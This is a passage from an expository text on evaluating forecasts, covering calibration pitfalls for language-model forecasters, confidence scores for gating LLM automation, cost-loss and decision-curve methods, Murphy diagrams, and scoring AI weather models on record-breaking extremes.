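Researchers face all these problems when they test language models on questions about future events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses a papal election to show that a better-calibrated forecast can be less useful. A forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated, because one of them wins. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to everyone else. This second forecast is more useful but looks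 worse calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners won when the forecast was 10%.

Part of that gap was unavoidable because at most one of the five could become pope, so the observed frequency had to be 0% or 20%. Proper scores rank the forecasters more sensibly. The second forecaster has a Brier score of 0.0085 and a logarithmic score of 0.032, compared with 0.0099 and 0.056 for the first.

Average Brier scores also mislead when questions have different base rates, because very rare and very common events produce low scores anyway, as *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) notes. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the other questions scores 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but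 improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the other questions scores about 0.10 and looks better. Always stating the base rates would score 0.149, so predicting the rare events perfectly improves the average by only 0.024. Scoring the two groups separately would show which kind of question each forecaster predicts well.

Accuracy is even worse, because it treats forecasts of 51% and 99% the same. Paleka and colleagues would use it only as a sanity check. They recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration. If a system does better on all of them, they would also measure its advantage over other forecasters, for example by its profits in a prediction market.

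Proper scores also encourage honest probabilities less reliably when only the top-ranked system wins. Many questions about 2025 depended on the result of the 2024 US presidential election. A system that treated one result as certain would score badly if it was wrong, but it could be more likely to rank first than an honest forecaster who allowed for both results. Testing over several separate periods makes this gamble less likely to succeed.

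Wrong labels are especially harmful for rare events. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% when an automated system determined the answers to generated questions. If the system mislabels 1% of the events that happen and 1% of those that don't, an event with a true chance of 0.1% will appear to happen 1.1% of the time. A forecaster would score best by stating 1.1%, and the operator with a threshold of 0.5% would take needless precautions. Such a test cannot check probabilities below about 1% unless someone verifies the labels.

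### Confidence scores that let wrong answers through

A company can use a confidence score to decide which of a language model's answers to act on without human review. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared several such scores on 10,705 answers from a small model. About 81% of the answers were correct, and nearly all the questions asked for information from a given passage.

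The model supplied two of the scores, one while answering and one when asked to judge its answer in a separate call. A third came from Laya, a model built to answer typed questions with probabilities. A fourth was the average probability of the words in the answer. For a fifth, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict correctness from the model's internal activity. The last column below shows the share of all answers that could be approved using each score while keeping the approved answers at least 95% accurate.

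| Confidence score | ECE | Resolution | Wrong answers accepted at 0.5 | Answers approved at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own score | 0.07 | 0.012 | 91.0% | 0.0% |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.029 | 69.9% | 0.2% |
| Model as judge | 0.07 | 0.029 | 59.7% | 0.5% |
| Word probabilities | 0.11 | 0.051 | 44.4% | 15.4% |
| Trained classifier | 0.22 | 0.064 | 17.9% | 62.1% |

The three scores with the lowest ECE accepted most of the wrong answers. A constant score of 81% would have had an ECE of zero and accepted all of them.

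The comparison at a threshold of 0.5 somewhat favors the trained classifier. It was underconfident, so it rejected many answers that were more likely right than wrong. A calibrated score should accept such answers at 0.5, and an operator who needs 95% accuracy should set a higher threshold. But the trained classifier's lead is even clearer in the last column, where each score has its own threshold. Recalibrating the classifier cut its ECE to 0.006 and its Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09 without changing the order of the answers.

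The results come from one small model, and a stronger one might judge its own answers better. The threshold also transferred poorly to six other sets of questions, where the answers that the trained classifier accepted at 0.5 were 88% accurate, down from 95%. Even with a new threshold chosen for those questions, the classifier could accept only 20.7% of answers if the accepted answers had to be 95% accurate.

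Resolution alone doesn't determine how useful a score is either. Laya and the model as judge had the same resolution, but at a 90% accuracy target, Laya could approve 57.3% of answers and the judge only 0.5%. The judge used 13 distinct values, which left few places to put a threshold. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) discusses how forecasts with equal resolution can rank in opposite orders at different thresholds.

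In one example, an event occurs in 200 of 1,000 cases. Forecaster A gives a probability of 80% in 100 cases and 13.3% in the other 900. Forecaster B gives 40% in 500 cases and 0% in the rest. If both are perfectly calibrated, both have a resolution of 0.04 and a Brier score of 0.12. Someone who acts only when the probability is above 60% would find A useful but would never act on B's forecasts. Someone who acts above 10% would act in every case using A's forecasts, but could safely rule out half of the cases using B's.

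## Weighting errors by what they cost

Which of the two forecasters in the last example is better depends on the probability at which someone acts. That probability depends on how serious each kind of error is.

### When to act

Suppose protection against an event costs *C* whether or not the event happens, and an unprotected event costs a larger amount, *L*. If the probability of the event is *p*, protecting costs *C* and doing nothing has an expected cost of *pL*. Protecting is cheaper when *pL* is greater than *C*, so the rule is to act when

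*p* > *C*/*L*

If gritting a road costs $1,000 and an untreated frost does $20,000 of damage, the crew should grit whenever the chance of frost is above 5%. If grit prevents only part of the damage, *L* is the part it prevents. The operator in the last section who took precautions when the chance of an accident was above 0.5% was treating an accident as 200 times as costly as the precautions.

The ratio also gives the exchange rate, the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. Someone with perfect forecasts would still pay *C* before every event. Compared with that, a false alarm wastes *C* and a miss costs an extra *L* − *C*. For the road crew, these amounts are $1,000 and $19,000, so the exchange rate is 19. A threshold of *t* corresponds to an exchange rate *r* of (1 − *t*)/*t*, so *t* = 1/(1 + *r*). *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction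 models* gives an example in which missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary procedure. A patient should then have the procedure when the risk is above 1/5, or 20%.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces this cost model to a 1922 article on weather warnings. The idea behind it goes back at least to 1890, when Nichols, whom Murphy quotes, argued that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might not justify an ordinary forecast.

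Peirce had already put a price on errors in the 1884 paper that introduced his skill score. If each hit earns a profit of *g* and each false alarm causes a loss of *l*, the average profit per forecast is

(*ga* − *lb*)/*n*

where *a* and *b* are again the numbers of hits and false alarms among *n* forecasts. Murphy thinks this may have been the first mathematical treatment of the economic value of weather forecasts.

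Finley's tornado forecasts had 28 hits and 72 false alarms, so acting on them did more good than harm if a hit was worth more than 72/28, or 2.6, times the harm from a false alarm. But if a hit was worth more than about 117 times that harm, warning every district every day would have been even better, because the 23 extra hits would have outweighed the 2,680 extra false alarms. These two ratios correspond to tornado probabilities of 28% and 0.85%, which are the shares of Finley's tornado and no-tornado forecasts that a tornado followed. Someone who needed a probability above 28% to justify taking shelter shouldn't have acted even on a warning, and someone who needed less than 0.85% should have taken shelter without one.

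### Economic value and net benefit

Researchers at the European weather center, ECMWF, took up the cost–loss model in the late 1990s. According to ECMWF's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, many users then found the standard scores for ensembles difficult to understand. Richardson (2000), in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, applied the model to the center's forecasts. Relative economic value is the share of the possible savings that a forecast delivers:

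value = (cost without forecasts − cost with forecasts)/(cost without forecasts − cost with perfect forecasts)

Without forecasts, a user either always or never protects, whichever is cheaper. For a user with a *C*/*L* of 5% and an *L* of 1, never protecting would have cost 51, one for each tornado. Following Finley's forecasts would have cost 5 for his 100 warnings and 23 for the tornadoes he missed, 28 in all. Perfect forecasts would have cost 51 × 0.05, or 2.55. The value of his forecasts is therefore (51 − 28)/(51 − 2.55), or 0.47.

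| *C*/*L* | Exchange rate | Value of Finley's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 | −0.69 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.15 |
| 1.8% | 54 | 0.52 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.86 |

The value peaks where *C*/*L* equals the base rate, and the peak equals the Peirce skill score of 0.523. Peirce's score is therefore the value of a forecast to the users who gain most from it. Other users gain less, and ECMWF advises those with a negative value to ignore the forecasts and follow the cheaper fixed policy. ECMWF also found its ensemble more valuable than its single high-resolution forecast at every cost–loss ratio. The ensemble gives probabilities, so each user can apply their own threshold instead of getting the same yes or no as everyone else.

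Medical researchers use a related measure called net benefit, which is Peirce's profit divided by *g*. At a threshold of *t*, it is

*a*/*n* − (*b*/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Net benefit is measured in hits per case, and each false alarm cancels a fraction of a hit. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* gives an example involving men with a raised level of PSA, a blood protein that can indicate prostate cancer. Doctors could biopsy all of them or only those who test positive for a second marker. The table gives the results per 1,000 men, 250 of whom have cancer, for a doctor who would accept nine unnecessary biopsies to avoid missing one cancer (a threshold of 10%).

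| | Cancers found | Unnecessary biopsies | Net benefit per 1,000 men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy everyone | 250 | 750 | 250 − 750/9 = 166.7 |
| Use the marker | 220 | 500 | 220 − 500/9 = 164.4 |
| Biopsy no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The marker avoids 250 unnecessary biopsies but misses 30 cancers, so it avoids 8.3 biopsies for each cancer it misses. That isn't enough for this doctor, but it would be for one who would accept one missed cancer to avoid 8 unnecessary biopsies.

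A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with lines for treating everyone and treating no one. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* credits the method to Vickers and Elkin, who published it in 2006. The method helps when other measures conflict. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models for predicting prostate cancer. One was better at ranking men by risk, but its probabilities were somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can't choose a model from those two facts alone, but the decision curves show which has the higher net benefit at that doctor's threshold.

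### The exchange rates built into common scores

Every score for yes-or-no forecasts determines how probable an event must be before a forecaster who wants the best expected score should warn of it. The score therefore sets how many false alarms count as much as one missed event, whether or not the evaluator chose that number.

Accuracy gives one point for a correct warning and one point for correct silence, so a missed event counts the same as a false alarm. If the event has probability *p*, a warning is correct with probability *p* and silence with probability 1 − *p*, so warning gives higher expected accuracy when *p* is above 50%.

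The Peirce skill score, as shown earlier, counts one miss as much as (1 − *s*)/*s* false alarms, where *s* is the base rate. Forecasters therefore maximize their expected score by warning whenever the chance of the event is above *s*. For an event with a base rate of 1%, that means warning whenever the chance is above 1%. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, object that this could produce so many false alarms that the public stops trusting the service. Forecasters also don't know the final base rate in advance, so they might use a threshold of 5% early in the year and 2% later.

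The threat score counts one miss as much as 1/*G* false alarms, where *G* is the score itself, so it pays to warn when

*p* > *G*/(1 + *G*) = F1/2

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that for calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best F1 the classifier can achieve. The threshold is therefore never above 50%, and it is lower for weaker classifiers. A classifier that can reach an F1 of 0.9 should flag cases with a predicted probability above 45%, while one that can reach only 0.2 should flag those above 10%.

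| Score | Threshold for the best expected score | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 1 |
| Peirce, base rate 20% | 20% | 4 |
| Peirce, base rate 1% | 1% | 99 |
| F1 or threat score, best F1 of 0.9 | 45% | 1.2 |
| F1 or threat score, best F1 of 0.2 | 10% | 9 |
| Extreme dependency score | 0% | unlimited |

To maximize F1, then, a system should warn more readily when it has less information. Lipton and colleagues show that a classifier with no information gets its best expected F1 by flagging every case, however rare the event. They studied tagging medical articles with 26,853 subject labels. If a classifier loses the information it needs to recognize a rare label, it gets the best F1 averaged over labels by applying that label often. Whether to flag a case also depends on the other cases in the test. The classifier should flag a case with a probability of 10% if it is the riskiest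 in its batch, but not in a large batch where all the others have a probability of 50%, because the threshold there is about 33%.

The same property can make the threat score a poor fit for early warnings. Forecasts made further ahead are less skillful, so forecasters score better by issuing early warnings at lower probabilities. Taggart and colleagues point out that a weather service may want a higher threshold for early warnings, so that it has to withdraw fewer of them.

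Performance targets can even give forecasters a reason to change their warning threshold during the year. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology aims for a hit rate of at least 70% and a false alarm ratio of at most 40% for fire weather warnings each year. Taggart and colleagues calculate that an idealized forecaster could start the year by warning when the chance of dangerous fire weather reached about 30%. But if, near the end of the year, the hit rate was comfortably above its target and the false alarm ratio was still too high, the best way to meet both targets would be to warn only when dangerous fire weather was almost certain.

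Machine learning researchers mostly use measures that weight errors in ways few people would choose. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, one each on machine learning, algorithmic fairness, and health. At the machine learning and fairness conferences, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy. In prostate cancer screening, accuracy implies a *C*/*L* of one half, as if erectile dysfunction caused by unnecessary treatment were half as bad as death.

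### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

Scoring the probabilities themselves still weights the possible thresholds, so it doesn't avoid the choice when the right threshold is unknown. The Brier score, as noted in the last section, weights them all equally. To see why, we can set *L* at 1, so that protection and a false alarm each cost *t* and a miss costs 1 − *t*. We can also assume that users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that all users receive a forecast of *p*.

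If the event doesn't happen, users with thresholds below *p* protected themselves needlessly. Their cost, averaged over all users, is the integral of *t* from 0 to *p*, which is *p*²/2. If the event does happen, users with thresholds above *p* are unprotected, and the average cost is the integral of 1 − *t* from *p* to 1, which is (1 − *p*)²/2. The forecast's Brier score is *p*² in the first case and (1 − *p*)² in the second, which is twice the average cost in both cases.

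This average can be nearly irrelevant to a particular user. Suppose an event has a base rate of 1% and a forecaster always says 1%. About 97% of the forecaster's Brier score then comes from thresholds above 2%, so an operator whose threshold for acting is about 1% would learn almost nothing from the score about the errors that matter to them.

Medical statisticians objected in 2017 that the Brier score gives weight to thresholds no doctor would consider. Flores and colleagues answer this objection by averaging only over a plausible range of thresholds. An evaluator moves every forecast outside the range to the nearest limit, calculates the Brier score, and subtracts the score that perfect forecasts would get after the same adjustment. The remainder comes only from errors at thresholds within the range. The restricted score is proper but not strictly proper, because it doesn't distinguish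 between forecasts on the same side of the range. If everyone's threshold is below 5%, a forecaster who believes a risk is 10% gets the same score for saying 40%.

The choice of the range of thresholds can reverse a ranking. Doctors may prescribe the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk of breast cancer, but guidelines set different risk thresholds, from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four risk models, including one they had tuned for a 2% threshold. The tuned model had by far the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Over the range from 1.66% to 3%, its score was the best, about 18% lower than theirs. A hospital choosing by the ordinary score would have rejected the best model for this decision, although that model would be a poor choice for decisions with much higher thresholds.

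### Murphy diagrams

An evaluator can plot the average cost of errors at each threshold instead of averaging over thresholds. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, call this plot a Murphy diagram. For yes-or-no events, the horizontal axis shows the threshold *t*, and the vertical axis shows the average cost when each false alarm costs *t* and each miss costs 1 − *t*. The area under the curve is half the Brier score.

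The two calibrated forecasters from the last section illustrate what the diagram adds. The event occurred in 200 of their 1,000 cases. A gave it an 80% chance in 100 cases and a 13.3% chance in the other 900, while B gave it a 40% chance in 500 cases and a 0% chance in the other 500.

| Threshold | Average cost, A | Average cost, B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.06 | 0.08 |
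| 90% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

At a threshold of 10%, for example, a user would act on all of A's forecasts and have 800 false alarms, at an average cost of 0.8 × 0.1, but would act on half of B's forecasts and have 300 false alarms. The curves cross at 30%. B is better for users with lower thresholds, A is better between 30% and 80%, and above 80% nobody acts on either. The Brier scores are equal because the areas under the two curves are the same.

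Ehm and colleagues emphasize the case where the curves don't cross. Every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of the costs in the diagram, so a forecaster with a lower curve at every threshold is at least as good under all of them. Users then don't need to agree on costs to choose between the forecasters. When the curves do cross, the diagram shows which users should prefer which forecaster. With few events, a small gap between the curves could be due to chance, so Ehm and colleagues also plot the difference with a confidence band.

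### A fixed-risk score for warnings with several levels

Many warnings have more than two levels. The equitable scoring matrices described earlier derive their weights from base rates. Taggart and colleagues instead let the warning service choose a weight for each boundary between levels, along with the boundaries themselves and a risk parameter α between 0 and 1. For a boundary with weight *w*, the penalty is α*w* for a miss and (1 − α)*w* for a false alarm. Forecasters get the best expected score by choosing the highest level whose probability of being reached or exceeded is above 1 − α. This threshold stays the same all year, so the researchers call the method a fixed-risk framework.

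They tested it on rain forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales, with boundaries at 50 and 100 mm a day, weighted 1 and 4. They set α at 0.75, so a miss counted three times as much as a false alarm, and forecasters should have warned once the chance of crossing a boundary reached 25%.

| | Up to 50 mm fell | 50–100 mm fell | Over 100 mm fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No warning** | 0 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
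| **Heavy rain warning** | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| **Very heavy rain warning** | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |

The researchers compared an automated system with the official forecasts, which meteorologists edit by hand. The published counts for 78,713 one-day forecasts give an average penalty per thousand forecasts of 7.05 for the automated system and 7.21 for the official forecasts. That difference was not statistically significant, but the two made very different errors. The automated system gave no warning before 37 of the 114 very heavy rainfalls, compared with 13 for the official forecasts. The official forecasts included 154 very heavy rain warnings that turned out too high, compared with 21 for the automated system. Misses made up 87% of the automated system's penalty and about half of the official forecasts' penalty.

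The near tie therefore depends on the exchange rate. With the same warnings, the official forecasts would have had the lower penalty at any exchange rate above about 3.2. In practice, though, forecasters would have changed their warnings to suit the new rate.

The weights matter too, because if both boundaries had the same weight, a system that predicted the most dangerous rain poorly could still score well, since such rain is rare. When the harm is difficult to measure, Taggart and colleagues suggest making each weight inversely proportional to how often the weather has exceeded that boundary over a long period. This is only a rough substitute for measuring harm, since an event can be rare without being especially harmful. They also offer a version that reduces the penalty for near misses, so a forecaster who expected just under 100 mm loses little if 101 mm falls.

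### When costs are unknown or users disagree

The main objection to cost-based scores is that someone has to supply the costs. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast irradiation, notes that in most applications the profit from a hit and the loss from a false alarm are unknown and impossible to measure. These costs and benefits also differ between users, as Köppen pointed out about weather forecasts in 1893. He added that a person who could have predicted the bad weather unaided might find even the most successful warnings useless.

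A user needs to know only how much worse one kind of error is than the other, not the absolute harm of each. A doctor may be unable to put a price on a missed cancer but still able to say how many unnecessary biopsies would be too many. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) stress in *Extensions to decision curve analysis* that an evaluator can draw the curves directly from a set of predictions and outcomes, without outside data on costs or preferences. Users can then read the result at their own threshold, and they don't have to agree on one if the same model is better across the whole range of plausible thresholds.

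An evaluation weights errors against each other even when the developer doesn't choose the weights. A developer who reports only accuracy counts every error equally, and one who tunes a threshold for the best F1 weights false positives against false negatives at a rate that depends on how good the classifier is. These implicit weights are no better supported than an openly stated estimate, and they are harder for others to challenge.

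Public warnings are the difficult case, because one threshold has to serve everyone. Taggart and colleagues recommend asking the community which risks it will tolerate. They cite a study in which false alarms reduced trust only moderately, while clear information about probabilities increased it by more. On that evidence, a range of thresholds would be acceptable, and publishing the probability with the warning would help people whose own threshold is different.

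A stronger defense of scores that ignore the consequences of errors is that they measure skill, which is different from usefulness. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, distinguish in this way between Peirce's skill score, known in medicine as the Youden index, and net benefit. Ebert and Milne likewise defend Peirce's score as a measure of skill. But this is no reason to choose the warning threshold that maximizes the score, because the right threshold depends on how much harm misses and false alarms do.

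Cost-based scores also have limits. Net benefit depends on the base rate, so a figure from a test set full of harmful prompts must be adjusted before it applies to ordinary traffic. The cost–loss model also treats each decision separately and assigns the thousandth false alarm the same cost as the first. That is wrong if people stop responding to warnings, or if a team can review only 100 flagged cases a day. When review capacity is fixed, Flores and colleagues recommend judging a system by the cases it ranks highest, because capacity rather than cost determines how many it can flag.

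## AI weather models and record-breaking events

AI models now match or beat the best physics-based weather forecasts on average error. In 2026 researchers disagreed about whether this is also true of record heat, cold and wind, partly because they scored the forecasts differently.

Most of the AI models in this dispute learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. They are compared mainly with HRES, the European weather center's high-resolution forecast, which solves physical equations for the atmosphere. HRES produces one possible course of the weather, while an AI model trained to minimize squared error produces something closer to the average of all possible courses, so its forecasts tend to be less extreme.

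### Ahead on average and behind on records

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. A record was any temperature or wind speed beyond the most extreme ERA5 value for that cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. With two checks a day in every cell, heat records made up about 0.09% of cases, too few to affect an average much.

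Over all cases, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), and all three AI models had smaller wind errors at nearly every lead time. For record-breaking events alone, HRES had the smallest errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models extrapolate poorly, as if the most extreme weather in their training data put a soft cap on their forecasts.

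### The forecaster's dilemma

Testing forecasts of records only on cases where a record fell ignores every false alarm. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) warn in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that under such a test "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". The public often judges forecasters this way. After the 2008 financial crisis, economists who had predicted it gained a reputation for superior foresight. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake, though they were later acquitted.

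Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes that had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best possible forecaster could predict a third of the variance. Another forecaster, the "extremist", had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
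| Always says 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The highest 5% of outcomes average about 2.06. The best forecasts for those cases average only 0.69, because much of what made the outcomes so high was unpredictable. The extremist's forecasts average 3.19, which is closer. The extremist's advantage on these cases is largest when outcomes are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the simulated outcomes much more predictable, the best forecaster scored best on the extreme cases too.

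The simulation also casts doubt on the soft cap. The best forecast averages 0.67 when the outcome is 2, and 1 when it is 3. The average shortfall grows in proportion to the outcome, from 1.33 to 2, even though nothing limits the forecasts. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove that even an ideal forecast of the mean falls short, on average, of outcomes selected for being extreme. If the forecaster's information stays the same, selecting more extreme outcomes never reduces this shortfall. Errors that grow with the size of the record are therefore weak evidence that AI models can't extrapolate.

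Zhang and colleagues checked for the dilemma by selecting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, which avoids the problem. In the cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast adapted for daily operations had forecast a record, HRES still had the smaller errors. This is useful evidence, but the sample was much smaller and left out every case where only one of the two models had forecast a record. They also shifted the forecasts up and down to compare the models' false alarms at the same hit rate. HRES did better than GraphCast at every lead time.

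### Two scores with different winners

Zhang then joined some of the researchers who had reached the opposite conclusion. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with operational versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a newer AI model, Aurora. They used forecasts for 1 to 10 days ahead from 708 start times in 2022 and kept the earlier definition of a record. They used the same set of weather estimates to start all four models and to check the forecasts.

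The outcome-weighted squared error creates the dilemma. If *x* is the forecast, *y* the outcome and *t* the old record, it is the average of (*x* − *y*)² over only the cases where *y* is above *t* (or below it, for cold). Suppose the record is 40 °C and tomorrow has a 10% chance of reaching 42 °C and will otherwise reach 36 °C. A forecaster who predicts 42 °C on every such day gets a perfect score, despite being wrong nine times out of ten.

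The threshold-weighted squared error, which Robert Taggart proposed in 2022, includes every case but counts only the part of the error that concerns values beyond the record. The easiest definition uses *u* = *x* − *t* and *v* = *y* − *t*, the amounts by which the forecast *x* and the outcome *y* exceed the record *t*.

| | Record broken | Record not broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Record forecast** | (*u* − *v*)² | *u*² − 2*uv* |
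| **No record forecast** | *v*² | 0 |

If the record is 40 °C, a forecast of 38 °C for a day that reaches 42 °C is a miss, and its threshold-weighted score is 2², or 4. A forecast of 42 °C for a day that reaches only 38 °C is a false alarm, and its score is 2² + 2 × 2 × 2, or 12. The false alarm's penalty is three times as large, although the ordinary squared error is 16 in both cases.

The penalties have to differ for the mean to remain the best forecast. Any forecast of a record receives a penalty of *u*² − 2*uv*, plus *v*² if the record falls. The *v*² term does not depend on the forecast, so the expected penalty is lowest when *u* equals the mean of *v*. If the mean outcome is below the old record, forecasting a record always has a higher expected penalty than not forecasting one. When outcomes are spread evenly around their mean, the best strategy is therefore to forecast a record only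 if it is more likely than not. Biegert and colleagues caution that the factor of three is a mathematical property of the score and does not measure the harm the errors cause. A service that issues heat warnings at a probability of 20% would want misses to count for more than false alarms.

The two scores produced nearly opposite rankings. HRES generally had the lowest outcome-weighted error for heat, cold and wind at all lead times, and Pangu-Weather the highest. HRES had a considerably higher threshold-weighted error than all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally best on this score.

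### Misses and false alarms

The contingency tables show the reason for the reversal. Biegert and colleagues report the miss rates, false alarm ratios and frequency biases below for heat records, with all lead times combined. The threat score can be calculated from the miss rate and the false alarm ratio.

| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that were false alarms | Frequency bias | Threat score |
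|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 0.27 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 0.16 |

Misses made up 58% of Aurora's threshold-weighted error. False alarms made up 86% of HRES's, so the outcome-weighted score left out most of HRES's error.

For every 100 heat records, HRES caught 53 and raised 99 false alarms, while Aurora caught 27 and raised 11. HRES therefore caught about 26 more records but raised 88 more false alarms, or 3.3 for each extra record. HRES is the better choice for someone who considers a miss worse than 3.3 false alarms, and Aurora is better for anyone else. For cold and wind records, that threshold is only about two false alarms. HRES has a slightly higher threat score on heat because, at scores of around 0.25, the threat score counts a miss as much as about four false alarms. HRES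 would have a much larger lead on Peirce's score, about 0.53 to 0.27, because that score nearly equals the hit rate for events this rare.

Biegert and colleagues attribute HRES's lead on the outcome-weighted score to its forecasting extremes more often, but that can't be the whole explanation. If a forecaster in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues picked each forecast at random from the outcomes that were possible given the evidence, its forecasts would be extreme as often as the outcomes. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, they would be too low by as much as the best forecaster's, on average, and would also have random errors. Their squared error would be about 2.8, worse than the best forecaster's 2.12. The simulation's extremist forecaster won because its forecasts were biased, not because they varied more. HRES did forecast too many heat records, which suggests a similar bias. But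 it forecast about as many cold and wind records as occurred, so its lead on those records suggests that it had relevant information the AI models lacked. Part of its lead may also come from checking the forecasts against weather estimates produced by HRES's own forecasting system.

### More moderate extremes and 17 measures

Different scores also give conflicting results for less extreme weather. *An extension of WeatherBench 2 to binary hydroclimatic forecasts* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied 17 yes-or-no measures to forecasts for 2020 from HRES, its ensemble and the three AI models that Zhang and colleagues later tested. It defined an event as a day in the wettest or warmest tenth for its location.

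Their preferred measure was the ROC skill score. A ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false positive rate at every warning threshold, and the skill score rescales the area under the curve so that guessing gets 0 and perfect discrimination gets 1. For warm days, HRES, GraphCast and FuXi all scored 0.68 3 days ahead. At 10 days, HRES scored 0.42, GraphCast 0.39 and FuXi 0.32.

The ensemble scored far higher, with 0.92 at 3 days and 0.86 at 10 days, but the comparison is uneven. A yes-or-no forecast has a single point on its ROC curve, so its ROC skill score equals its Peirce score. An ensemble gives probabilities, so its score includes credit for performance at many thresholds.

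For wet days at 10 days ahead, FuXi had a better Brier score than HRES but a worse ROC skill score (0.08 against 0.16). The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is the share of forecasts that are wrong, so a model can improve it by seldom forecasting a rare event. When Zhao and colleagues raised the threshold for a wet day from the top fifth to the top hundredth, GraphCast's ROC skill score at 5 days ahead fell from 0.43 to 0.23, as expected if heavier rain is harder to predict. But one minus its Brier score rose from 0.81 to 0.98, so a developer who tracked only that number would have thought the model was best at forecasting the most extreme rain.

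### Calibration and potential skill

To find out why the threshold-weighted errors differed, Biegert and colleagues used isotonic regression to separate miscalibration from discrimination, much as Murphy did for the Brier score. Discrimination was similar for all four models, though Pangu-Weather's was consistently the lowest. Most of the differences came from miscalibration, which rose sharply with lead time for HRES. A forecast is miscalibrated in this sense if it differs from the mean outcome that follows it. HRES is designed to produce one realistic course of the weather rather than to forecast the mean, so some of its miscalibration results from its design. That miscalibration still matters to anyone who takes the HRES temperature at face value.

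*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, recalibrating every model before scoring it with the potential continuous ranked probability score. The ordinary continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) evaluates a full probability distribution by adding up its Brier scores over all possible thresholds. For a model that gives only one number, the researchers first turn each number into a distribution, based on the outcomes that followed similar forecasts. They choose the distributions that give the best possible CRPS on the test data, provided that a higher forecast never leads to a lower distribution. The score for records then counts only the thresholds beyond the old record. Unlike the outcome-weighted error, it penalizes any probability given to a record that doesn't happen.

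On 2020 forecasts checked against ERA5, GraphCast beat HRES for every type of record and every lead time. But in the 2022 forecasts, which all started from the same data, HRES was best at short lead times, while Aurora and GraphCast did better on cold records at medium and long lead times. This fits the idea that HRES's early advantage on records was partly real.

The potential score assumes that people using a forecast know how to correct for the model's past errors. If a forecast of 38 °C has often been followed by 41 °C, only a meteorologist who knows this can warn of a record that the model didn't forecast. The recalibration also uses the same outcomes it is scored on, which no real forecaster could do. When the researchers fitted it to 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020, HRES and Pangu-Weather mostly kept their ranking for the highest and lowest 1% of outcomes. But scores generally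 fell further short of the potential score at more extreme thresholds, where there were fewer past cases to learn from.

### Forecasts that give probabilities

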